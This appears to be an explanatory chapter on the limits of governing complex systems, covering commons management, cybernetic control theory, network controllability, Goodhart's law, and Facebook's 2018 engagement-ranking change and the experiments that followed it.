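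By 2005 national governments had much less control over their economies than in the 1960s. Mayntz and Scharpf attribute this to political decisions, though it might seem to prove Luhmann right. International trade and investment peaked just before the First World War, collapsed when governments put up barriers in the 1930s, and did not regain their earlier level until the end of the 1980s. Governments then abolished most controls on moving capital abroad, and afterwards had to compete for investors who could leave. This is awkward evidence for partial steering, because although governments chose the change, they misjudged its consequences and gave up powers they could not easily get back.

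### The mountain commons of Japan

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, researched how people managed shared resources without a market or a distant government in charge. Her examples in *Governing the commons* (Ostrom, 1990) include three Japanese mountain villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, studied by the political scientist Margaret McKean. Between 1600 and 1867, thousands of such villages held about 12 million hectares of forest and meadow in common. Villagers took timber, thatch, firewood and animal fodder from this land, and any household could have gained by taking too much.

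An assembly, usually of heads of households, made the rules. Rights belonged to households, and no household could split in two without permission, so a large family gained no extra share. The headman chose the date on which villagers could start gathering each plant. For scarce winter fodder, one village divided the land into zones and assigned them to different groups of households each year. Each household sent one adult, and everyone waited for the temple bell before cutting. The households later tied the dried grass into equal bundles and drew lots for them.

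Most villages hired "detectives", who patrolled on horseback in pairs. For a first or occasional offence, a detective might demand some cash and sake, which he could keep. The village also kept the illegal harvest and held the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine. Fines rose with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's unwillingness to make amends. In the worst cases, the village shunned or banished offenders.

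One former detective in Hirano recalled finding thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the permitted date. They needed the poles to hold up their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date so late that they would lose the crop. The village fined them but had them pay the money to the school. In this way it upheld the rule while acknowledging that the headman might have been wrong.

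McKean found no commons that suffered ecological destruction while it remained a commons. The villages had several advantages. Everyone knew which land and which households the rules covered, the population hardly grew, and families expected to need the same mountain for generations. People bound by the rules could help change them. These conditions match the opening entries in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table based on Ostrom's work. The table also includes monitors who answer to the users and penalties that depend on the seriousness of the offence.

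The irrigation canals around Valencia in Spain show better than a single village assembly how several centres of decision can work together. Farmers on each of the seven canals run their own affairs and elect an official, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal. The syndics jointly handle what no canal could settle alone. They meet every Thursday outside the cathedral as a water court, where the syndic whose canal is in dispute does not judge the case. They can then hold another meeting to agree on how all seven canals should cope with a drought.

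Farmers have shared water in this way for at least 550 years, and perhaps nearly a thousand. Peter Levine, who writes on civic life, notes that the system survived civil war and fascism but is now disappearing, as farmers move into high-rises and suburbs spread over the fields. The rules worked well among the farmers but gave them little power over the price of land.

### What global digital networks lack

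Social media platforms differ from Ostrom's villages, although both have monitors, rules and escalating penalties. A household in Hirano couldn't turn itself into ten households to get more fodder, but one person can run ten accounts on a platform, and a banned user can return under another name. The moderators work for the owner or its contractors, so they don't answer to the users. The people a platform harms may not be users, in which case they have no standing under its rules.

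From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on some policies, but a vote was binding only if 30% of users took part. In December 2012 the company proposed several changes, including an end to the votes. About 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the changes, but Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required some 300 million votes. The company made the changes anyway. In a village assembly, by contrast, a few dozen people could see one another and knew that their votes counted.

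Villages also need higher authorities to leave their rules alone. In June 2023, volunteers who run Reddit's discussion groups closed thousands of them to protest new charges for access to the site's data. Reddit told volunteers who kept their groups closed that it could replace them. The groups partly governed themselves, but only while the company allowed it.

Digital systems can meet some of these conditions. Wikipedia's volunteers write most of its rules, usually block repeat offenders for longer each time, and on the English-language site elect a committee to settle the worst disputes. But Wikipedia has no shareholders, and its editors, who share the task of writing an encyclopedia, have much more in common than the billions of people who use a commercial platform to advertise, argue or look at family photographs.

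### Governing the mix

Ostrom's farmers coordinated by agreement, Hayek's tin users by price, and an army coordinates by command. The British sociologist Jessop (1999) warns in *The Governance of Complexity and the Complexity of Governance* against assuming that cooperative networks will succeed wherever markets and hierarchies have failed. He thinks all three fail routinely. Networks, for example, need trust and can break down when their members compete. Simplified models and rules make a system easier to handle, but people then respond to the rules, which complicates the system again.

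*Metagovernance* means choosing which form of coordination handles which part of a problem and changing the mix when it fails. For example, to stop American hospitals from holding patient-donor pairs back from kidney exchange, Agarwal and colleagues proposed giving hospitals points for the pairs they submitted, to spend on transplants for their own patients. That would add something like a market to a central plan. Jessop expects metagovernance to achieve only local, provisional and partial success, since whoever adjusts the mix can make mistakes too.

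Governors also have interests, and they depend on the systems they are trying to change. Smith and Stirling (2006), in *Moving inside or outside?*, criticize experts who treat a governor as an engineer standing outside a machine, a view they call "steering as management". The German state of Lower Saxony, for example, holds 20% of the votes at Volkswagen, and many of its voters work there. In October 2015, shortly after Volkswagen admitted cheating on diesel emissions tests, the state's premier, Stephan Weil, let the company check a speech about the scandal before he gave it to the state parliament. Weil said he only wanted to get the facts and the law right.

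A government can't simply avoid such ties, because it needs the companies' money, skills and equipment to make the change. Smith and Stirling therefore want "steering as politics", with open argument about who benefits from the present system and who should choose its replacement. They partly acknowledge the drawback, which is that people can coordinate a change more easily once they stop arguing about its aim.

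### The Collingridge dilemma

Observing a technology's effects and correcting them takes time, and the technology may become hard to change in the meantime. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other machines, habits and businesses depend on it.

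Leaded petrol is a good example. General Motors engineers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and the fuel went on sale in 1923. After several workers at a New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning, the US government set up a committee, which in 1926 found no good grounds for a ban. Refineries and carmakers then built their products around the additive for decades. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

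But ignorance was only part of the problem. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Removing the lead decades later was still worthwhile, although it could not undo the harm to people who had already grown up with it. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, mostly because petrol contained less lead, though food companies had also stopped using lead solder in cans.

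Suppose that replacing a fuel additive costs a governor 1 unit now and 20 units once engines depend on it. If the chance that the additive proves harmful is p, and the harm it would do before being replaced is h, then the expected loss from waiting is p × (20 + h). With h at 10, that loss is 3 units if p is 10%, so it is better to act now, but only 0.6 units if p is 2%, so it is better to wait. The governor rarely knows p or h, so Collingridge recommended keeping later corrections cheap, which lowers the 20. For instance, a country might keep several kinds of fuel in use even if one seems best. Competition makes this difficult because a company that pays to keep its options open has higher costs than one that does not.

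### What would refute partial steering

Partial steering can seem to explain any result after the fact, because its defenders can attribute a policy's success to the right conditions and its failure to the limits of steering. Mayntz and Scharpf admit that their evidence, a mix of successes and failures, could support opposite conclusions. They looked for the conditions behind the successes, while Luhmann could treat the same successes as chance.

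Some supporters of the middle view speak of probabilities instead of limits. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) writes that a bridge between two large cities makes some futures more likely without determining any of them. This is sensible, but no single outcome can refute a claim that something became more likely. boyd therefore calls for evaluating changes as they happen, and complains that people who predict upheaval from AI have built few ways to check whether it is coming.

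The account becomes testable if its supporters name the favourable conditions before they look at the results. Suppose researchers examine 40 attempts at steering, 20 of which met the conditions. If 14 of those succeeded and only 5 of the others did, the conditions probably matter. If about the same number succeeded in each group, the theory doesn't explain why some attempts succeeded.

Ostrom ran a test of this kind, one that could have gone against her, in the 1970s. Reformers wanted to merge small American police departments because they expected large ones to perform better. She and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods in several cities and found no case in which a large centralized department did better overall. They also found that sharing crime laboratories and radio systems among many departments worked well. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and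 Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies of her design principles and found them well supported, though mostly for forests, fisheries and irrigation.

Other findings would count against partial steering by showing that governors have more control than it allows, or less. If governors regularly hit their targets whether or not the conditions held, the supposed limits would not exist. If carefully measured rule changes almost never affected the whole system, or their effects always faded, supporters of partial steering would have mistaken luck for influence. They would also be wrong if rivals always undid restraint, however well others could monitor or punish them.

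### Where the four accounts part

The four accounts disagree about whether a governor can know and do enough to steer, which is also a question in cybernetics, the study of control. They also disagree about whether new rules move outcomes in the intended direction and keep them there, and whether rivalry leaves governors any real choice.

| Account | Can a governor know and do enough? | Do new rules work as intended, and last? | Does rivalry remove the choice? |
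|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned order | Only for general rules or narrow tasks | Seldom, when they aim at particular results | No; rivalry brings out useful knowledge |
| Competition | Perhaps, but it makes little difference | Only until a rival gains by ignoring them | Yes, if the advantage is large and quick |
| Owners and lawmakers | Usually | Often, if the people with power want them to | Less than those people claim |
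| Partial steering | Enough for steps that they can correct | Yes, under conditions known beforehand | Sometimes, but agreements can change this |

The three questions can have different answers in the same case. The Tokugawa shoguns knew enough to restrain gunmaking, and the restraint lasted for generations, but a stronger rival eventually took the choice away.

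## How much a controller must know and do

The disagreement over what a governor can know and do is partly mathematical. Since the 1950s, researchers in cybernetics and control theory have proved limits that apply to any controller, from a thermostat to a ministry. Each proof depends on conditions, but people often leave these out when they apply the results to governments.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

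In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby described control as a game played on a table of letters. One player, D, represents disturbances and picks a row. The other, R, represents the regulator and picks a column after seeing the row. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
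| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

To get outcome a, R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It could also force b or c, but it would lose this control if it had fewer moves than D. Ashby's law covers tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes. Suppose D has r moves and R has c. Each outcome appears at most once per column, so it can cover at most c rows. Even with perfect play, R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c.

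For example, if a city's transport office faces 64 kinds of disruption and has 8 possible responses, at least 64/8 = 8 different outcomes will remain, however it matches responses to disruptions. Ashby preferred to measure variety by logarithms, which turns the law into V_O ≥ V_D − V_R, where V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses. In bits, V_D is 6 because 2^6 = 64, and V_R is 3, so V_O is at least 3 bits, or 8 outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, the office would need 64 responses. No new machine can get round this, because the law follows from counting the cells of a table and, as Ashby remarked, "owes nothing to experiment".

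The ban on repeated outcomes matters a great deal. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests and has only whisky, gin and sherry. Mr A and Mr C both drink sherry and Mrs B drinks gin, so the butler needs only two drinks to be ready for any of them. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to r/(ck), and with k = 4 the transport office could get down to two outcomes. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn therefore reject a popular version of the law, that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. They note that a bacterium finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

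A regulator also has to find out which disturbance it is facing. In another of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of whose manoeuvres have a variety of a million bits a day, so a complete account of them would take 10 million bits. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the complete account. Even with complete intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. He has to leave most decisions to officers on the spot, much as Hayek thought planners should leave them to people with local knowledge.

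### What the good regulator theorem proves

Ashby later worked with the engineer Roger Conant on what a regulator has to know. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, called the state of the system S, the regulator's response R and the outcome Z. S and R together determine Z. In a heated house, S might be the weather, R the boiler setting and Z the indoor temperature.

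They counted a regulator as optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The formula is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z and Σ means the sum over all outcomes. H(Z) is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

Suppose that in one kind of weather the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂, and that z₁ is at least as common as z₂ overall. This regulator is not optimal, because always giving the response that leads to z₁ would make the outcome more predictable. An optimal regulator can vary its response to a given state only if all the responses it uses there lead to the same outcome. Since that variation has no benefit, the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

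The theorem does not prove that the regulator contains a model in the ordinary sense, something that could predict what the system will do next. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that the best response may even be the same in every state. If a cellar stays cool in any weather as long as its door is shut, a shut door is an optimal regulator, even though it holds no information about the weather. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state exactly. It treats any predictable outcome as a success, so a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would count as a good regulator.

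Conant and Ashby granted that needlessly complicated regulators could do just as well without being models. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the 1970 paper does not establish what its title claims. It proves instead that an observer can always describe a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, though the beliefs may be trivial. In the online discussion *fixing the good regulator theorem*, one contributor complains that people have used the original result to make sweeping claims about how to organize society. That result does not show that a government needs a detailed model of the economy to steady prices.

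Some controllers work with very little information. James Watt's steam engines had a pair of spinning weights that swung outwards when the engine sped up, which reduced the supply of steam and slowed the engine down. The weights responded only to the engine's speed, whatever had changed it. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) uses this device as a standard example of feedback control.

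However, a regulator that waits for an error can never remove errors completely. In Conant and Ashby's example, a cow's brain makes its body produce more heat once its blood has cooled. The nerves in its skin do better because they detect cold air before the blood cools. Supporters of partial steering rely on later corrections, which are like the brain's response because some harm has to happen before anyone acts.

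### Cybersyn

Chile made the most ambitious attempt to run an economy on these ideas. Salvador Allende's socialist government, elected in 1970, nationalized much of the country's industry. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development agency, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help manage the nationalized industries. Beer had built his theory of organizations on Ashby's law. He wanted each factory to handle its own problems and pass up only those it could not solve, so that ministers would never face the full variety of the economy.

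The project, Cybersyn, had four parts. A telex network linked factories to Santiago. Software on a mainframe checked daily figures, such as output and absences, for unusual changes. If something looked wrong, the factory's manager would hear first and have a set time to fix it before the warning went up a level. Programmers also worked on a simulator for trying out economic policies, and designers built an operations room with seven swivel chairs and screens on the walls.

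Only the telex network had a serious test. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the telex machines to find out where goods were short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks that were still running. According to the historian Eden Medina, the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. It probably helped keep food and fuel moving. But the strike ended in early November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet, so the government's survival wasn't due to the network alone. The operations room was still unfinished, and the network helped by letting people communicate quickly rather than by controlling anything automatically.

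In everyday use, Cybersyn's figures often arrived too late. One cement plant's manager noticed that coal was running low and travelled to the mine to resolve the problem. Cybersyn's warning reached him several days later. By May 1973, the project had connected about a quarter of the nationalized firms to some degree.

On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, and the new regime abandoned Cybersyn. Nobody can know whether quicker reporting would have reduced Chile's shortages, whether managers would have begun to send false figures, or whether ministers would have left the factories alone, as Beer intended, once they could watch them every day. A few more years might not have settled these questions, because inflation ran to several hundred per cent in 1973, the United States was working against the government, and nobody could observe how Chile would have done without Cybersyn.

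### Driver nodes

Ashby's law counts a controller's responses but ignores who influences whom. Control theorists describe a network of n nodes, which might be people, genes or power stations, with the equation

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers, one for the state of each node at step t. A is an n × n table of weights, whose entry in row i and column j is how strongly node j affects node i one step later. The list u(t) contains the controller's signals at step t, and B records which nodes receive them. The network is *controllable* if some series of signals can take it from any state to any other in a finite number of steps.

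The engineer Rudolf Kalman found a test for this around 1960. It uses the table C = [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B], where B holds the immediate effect of the signals, AB their effect one step later, A²B two steps later, and so on. The network is controllable exactly when C has *rank* n, meaning that it contains n columns none of which is a combination of the others.

In a chain of five nodes, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5, with every weight equal to ½, a signal of 1 sent to node 1 becomes ½ at node 2, ¼ at node 3, ⅛ at node 4 and 1/16 at node 5. The matrix C has these five numbers, starting with 1, down its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its rank is 5. The controller can therefore produce any pattern across the chain by timing five signals.

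In a star network, node 1 is a hub with a link to each of four outer nodes. A signal to the hub reaches all four at the next step and then goes no further, so the rank is only 2. The controller can move the outer nodes only together. To control each one separately, it must also send signals directly to three of the outer nodes, which makes four signals in all.

Kalman's test requires knowing the weight of every link, and nobody knows them all for a large real network. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) presents a method that needs only a map of which nodes link to which. It relies on an older result that if a network passes the test for one choice of nonzero weights, it passes for almost all of them. The method looks for a *maximum matching*, the largest set of links in which no two share a starting node or an end node. Each node with no matched link pointing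 to it is a *driver node* and needs its own signal. If there are none, one driver is enough.

In the chain, all four links belong to the matching. Only node 1 has no link pointing to it, so it is the single driver. In the star, every link starts at the hub, so the matching can contain only one of them. That leaves four drivers, the hub and three outer nodes, which is the same number that Kalman's test gave.

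Liu and colleagues applied the method to dozens of real networks. Networks of genes that switch one another on and off needed signals to about 80% of their nodes, compared with about a third for the Texas power grid and a sixth for the nervous system of a small worm. Several social networks needed very few of these driver nodes, which suggested that a handful of people could in principle control them. In general, the hardest networks to control had few links, most of them concentrated on a few hubs. The drivers tended not to be hubs, because when many links point to a node, at least one of them is usually matched.

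These counts depend on an assumption about what a node does when left alone. The 2011 paper used a continuous-time version of the equation, in which a node keeps its value unless another node or a signal changes it. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* that real nodes rarely behave like this. Proteins break down, animals die, and nerve cells return to rest. If each node fades at its own rate, the effect in the equation is the same as adding a link from each node to itself. No two of these self-links share a starting node or an end node, so together they match every node, and any network then needs only one driver. In the star, the outer nodes would fade at different speeds, so a controller could control them separately by timing its signals to the hub.

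A single signal may still have to be connected to many nodes. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (Nepusz and Vicsek, 2011) notes that under the matching method the signal has to go directly to every node. Cowan and colleagues showed that it only has to go to enough nodes for its influence to spread to the rest. According to *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016), the original count returns if every node fades at exactly the same rate. Cowan and colleagues accepted the mathematics of the 2011 paper and called their own conclusion about a single signal neither reasonable nor practical for real networks. Because a modelling choice can reduce the count from 80% of the nodes to one, the count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to govern.

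### The cost of control

Kalman's test gives only a yes or no, as Lindmark and Altafini (2018) point out in *Minimum energy control for complex networks*. A controller also needs to know how hard it must push. Engineers measure this by adding up the squares of the controller's signals, and they call the total *control energy*. In a machine, it may correspond to real energy. For a social network, *Controlling complex networks* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of the effort needed to change a few people's opinions.

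The smallest possible energy depends on a table called the *controllability Gramian*:

W = BB′ + ABB′A′ + A²BB′(A′)² + … + A^(T−1)BB′(A′)^(T−1)

T is the number of steps the controller has, and the prime means swapping a table's rows and columns. W summarizes how the signals can move the network in that time. If the network starts at zero, the least energy that takes it to a target state x_f is x_f′W⁻¹x_f, where W⁻¹ is the inverse of W. Some targets take much less energy than others. Among targets of length 1, whose n squared numbers add up to 1, the easiest to reach takes 1/λ_max and the hardest 1/λ_min, where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of W. Each eigenvalue measures how far signals of a fixed total energy can move the network in a particular direction.

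*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) illustrates the problem with the chain whose weights are all ½. With five nodes, raising node 1 from 0 to 1 takes 1 unit of energy. Raising node 5 to 1 takes a signal of 16, because the signal halves four times on the way, and that uses 16², or 256, units of energy. With ten nodes, the last one takes 262,144 units, and with twenty, about 275 billion. All these chains pass Kalman's test, but a controller with limited energy cannot raise the last node of a long one to 1.

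Pasqualetti and colleagues also studied networks in which influence is equal in both directions and disturbances die away. They proved that if the number of controlled nodes stays the same while such a network grows, the energy needed to reach the hardest target rises at least exponentially. Suppose a network has 100 nodes, and its slowest-fading pattern keeps 80% of its size at each step. With one controlled node, their formula gives a minimum of more than 5 × 10^18 units of energy for that target. With ten controlled nodes, the minimum is about 20. If the controlled nodes are a fixed share of the network, some networks can grow indefinitely without requiring more energy.

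Having few drivers can therefore be a disadvantage. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, simulated networks of 100 nodes and checked whether a controller working with ordinary computer precision could bring them close to a chosen state. Among the networks with six or eight links per node, those that needed the fewest drivers were almost never controllable in practice. Each driver had to act through a long chain, and small errors became as much of a problem as the energy required. Adding a few signals in the right places greatly reduced the energy needed.

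Dividing up the work also helps. Pasqualetti and colleagues split a network into clusters and gave each one its own controllers, including every node on its border. The effort needed to control the network then depended on the clusters and the strength of the ties between them, not on the size of the whole network. This resembles the way Valencia's farmers run their canals. But the result only partly supports polycentric governance, because the controllers in the model all work towards the same target.

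### What carries over to societies

Nobody could write down the table A for a society. Liu and Barabási write that a controller would need a map of the links, the rules by which each node changes, and the numbers in those rules. They judge that having all three at once is still infeasible for most complex systems. In a society the links also change, sometimes because of the control itself. If a platform shows people less of what they like, they may follow different accounts or leave.

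Societies are not linear either. In the equation, doubling a signal doubles its effect. In Schelling's model, the same reduction in what households demand can change the map a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much they demanded before. Influence weakens with distance in the chain, but a rumour about a bank can grow as it spreads. The effort needed to control a society therefore need not grow exponentially. Amplifying feedback can let a small intervention cause a large change, but it also makes it harder to choose which change.

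The biggest difference is the aim. Mathematical controllability means being able to give every node any value, regardless of the others, and few governors want that. A central bank wants average prices to rise slowly and does not care about the price of each loaf. In the star, setting each outer node separately takes four signals, but setting their average takes only one, sent to the hub. *Optimizing target nodes selection for the control energy of directed complex networks* (Chen and Yong, 2019) cites research showing that the energy needed rises exponentially with the number of nodes a controller tries to set, so a governor can use much less energy by aiming at fewer things.

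Ashby's law applies to society better than the network results do because it does not assume linearity or fixed links. It is still an objection to trying to decide every detail, but a much weaker one to trying to move an average or avoid a few disasters, because many different states of society would achieve those aims.

### Goodhart's law

In Ashby's game, D moves first and R replies. But governments usually have to announce their rules first, and people then look for the replies that suit them best, including some the government never thought of. In effect, they add rows to the table after the regulator has chosen its moves.

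The British economist Charles Goodhart described a result of this in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control purposes. Goodhart's law is now better known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

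At various times from December 1973, the Bank of England penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, under a scheme nicknamed the corset. Banks responded by guaranteeing companies' debts so that other investors would lend the money, and this lending did not count towards the limit. The official measure of the money supply grew more slowly, but companies could borrow much as before. After the government abolished the corset in June 1980, a lot of this lending returned to the banks' books and the measure jumped, growing far faster that year than the government's target of 7 to 11%. Ministers had chosen the target because they expected inflation to follow the money supply, but inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983.

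Goodhart described a tendency, so a target can still do good while people game it. From 2004, English emergency departments had to treat and then discharge, admit or transfer almost all patients within four hours. Staff dealt with suspiciously many of them in the last few minutes before the deadline, and admitted some who might otherwise have gone home. But the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14%. The main way to meet the target was to treat people sooner, which was its purpose. In 2018 Facebook began to reward posts that drew comments, which are much easier to increase without making anybody better off.

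## What happens when a platform changes its feed

Facebook's decision to reward comments is the best-documented case of an owner changing a feed for a stated purpose. Frances Haugen, a product manager at the company, gave copies of internal documents to Congress and journalists in 2021, so outsiders can compare what the company announced with what its staff saw. Researchers have also run experiments testing whether changing a feed changes its users' political attitudes.

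### Thirty points for a comment

Like most large platforms, Facebook uses *engagement ranking*, which orders a feed by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or stay. On 11 January 2018 the company announced it would give more weight to "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family, and less to news and professional video. Zuckerberg said research had found that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

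The company said less about its other motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz, says that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that staff feared people would eventually stop using Facebook. One data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why" it had happened.

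Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* recounts that staff had a little over a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. They also used experiments, in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict which responses would lead people to post more. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting.

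A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, or a reshare without added text, was worth 5. A comment of about five or more different words was worth 30. The company then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The original weights did not distinguish between kind and hostile comments, so a stranger who wrote a five-word insult under a post added 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as many as 30 strangers who liked it.

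A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tried the scale at several strengths on some of its users before the launch. Such a test can show how those users respond, but not what publishers and politicians will post once the formula applies to everyone.

### What publishers and parties did

The company got some of the results it wanted. In tests that August, comments were falling more slowly and more people were using Facebook each day. Posts from close friends were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. Zuckerberg had predicted that people would spend less time on the site, but it is unclear whether they did. Hagey and Horwitz cite memos reporting a fall, while Metz cites a later note reporting a rise in time spent on the feed. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

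In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. One of them, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked in November and found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, at BuzzFeed and well beyond it.

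Political parties noticed the change too. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new formula had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

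These are the parties' own accounts, and parties that run nasty campaigns have a motive to blame Facebook for them. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. That count began in the autumn of 2017, before the new formula and during clashes over Catalan independence, so it is weak evidence about the formula's effect. The parties' story is still believable, because Facebook's own data on clicks pointed to the same incentive. Comments had been a rough sign of friendly conversation until Facebook made them a target, an example of Goodhart's law.

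The gain in engagement didn't last either. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that the formula no longer got people to visit more often.

### What the company knew

James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people together and did not understand how the change might backfire. It is plausible that in the first months the company did not understand how parties would respond. But some staff already knew that engagement ranking favoured divisive material. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) quotes a 2018 slide which said that Facebook's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness".

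A team under Carlos Gomez Uribe, who joined Facebook in 2017, had also proposed a partial remedy, which was to reduce the spread of whatever the most active accounts favoured. These accounts were unusually partisan, and someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence on the ranking than someone who interacted with 15. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, worried that the change would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followers. Executives were also concerned that some of the proposed changes would affect conservatives more, because Facebook had more far-right than far-left accounts and publishers in the United States. Zuckerberg approved the idea but cut its strength by 80%.

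After the November 2018 memo, the company could no longer claim ignorance about outrage. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had been reshared so many times that the reader neither knew nor followed the original author. In the spring of 2020 Facebook stopped boosting political and health posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares, after this reduced false content in tests. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. She wrote in a memo that he was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. Facebook also cut the value of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in the autumn of 2020, to zero, by which time the formula had been running for well over two years.

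Facebook probably did not foresee that parties would change their campaigns, but it knew about the effect from 2019 and kept most of the formula because it valued engagement. Responding to the reports, a spokesman asked, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions?" and said no, because partisan divisions had been growing for decades. According to FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company also said that contact with friends and family on Facebook was better for people than the alternative. Both statements may be true, but they don't address the staff's complaint that the formula rewarded publishers and parties for being angrier.

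### Switching ranking off

The documents do not show whether users' opinions changed. Meta, Facebook's parent company, and a group of outside academics tested this during the 2020 American election. One of their main measures was *affective polarization*, the difference between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December. These users spent much less time on both platforms. A Facebook employee had already noted in a May 2018 presentation, published by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, that usage drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off, which helps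 explain why it keeps ranking on.

Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that when the feed changed on Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarization, knowledge of the news or voter turnout.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a sister experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. For some of them, the researchers demoted all content from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics, cutting it from 54% to 36% of what those users saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and people became more likely to like, comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw. A further experiment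 removed all reshared posts, a much stronger version of the change Facebook's data scientist had proposed in 2019. By Iyer's account, untrustworthy news fell from 6.2% to 2.5% of the news sources people saw, but polarization did not change significantly.

A finding of "no detectable effect" does not rule out a small effect. The Facebook experiments could detect shifts in polarization down to very roughly 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). American affective polarization rose by about 1.1 standard deviations in the four decades to 2020, which is also about 0.03 a year. An algorithm could therefore have caused much of a typical year's increase without the researchers detecting it, and the experiments lasted only three months. Nyhan and colleagues also note that they could not measure the effects of years of earlier Facebook use.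 For ethical reasons, they chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, and increasing it might have had a larger effect.

### The emergency measures

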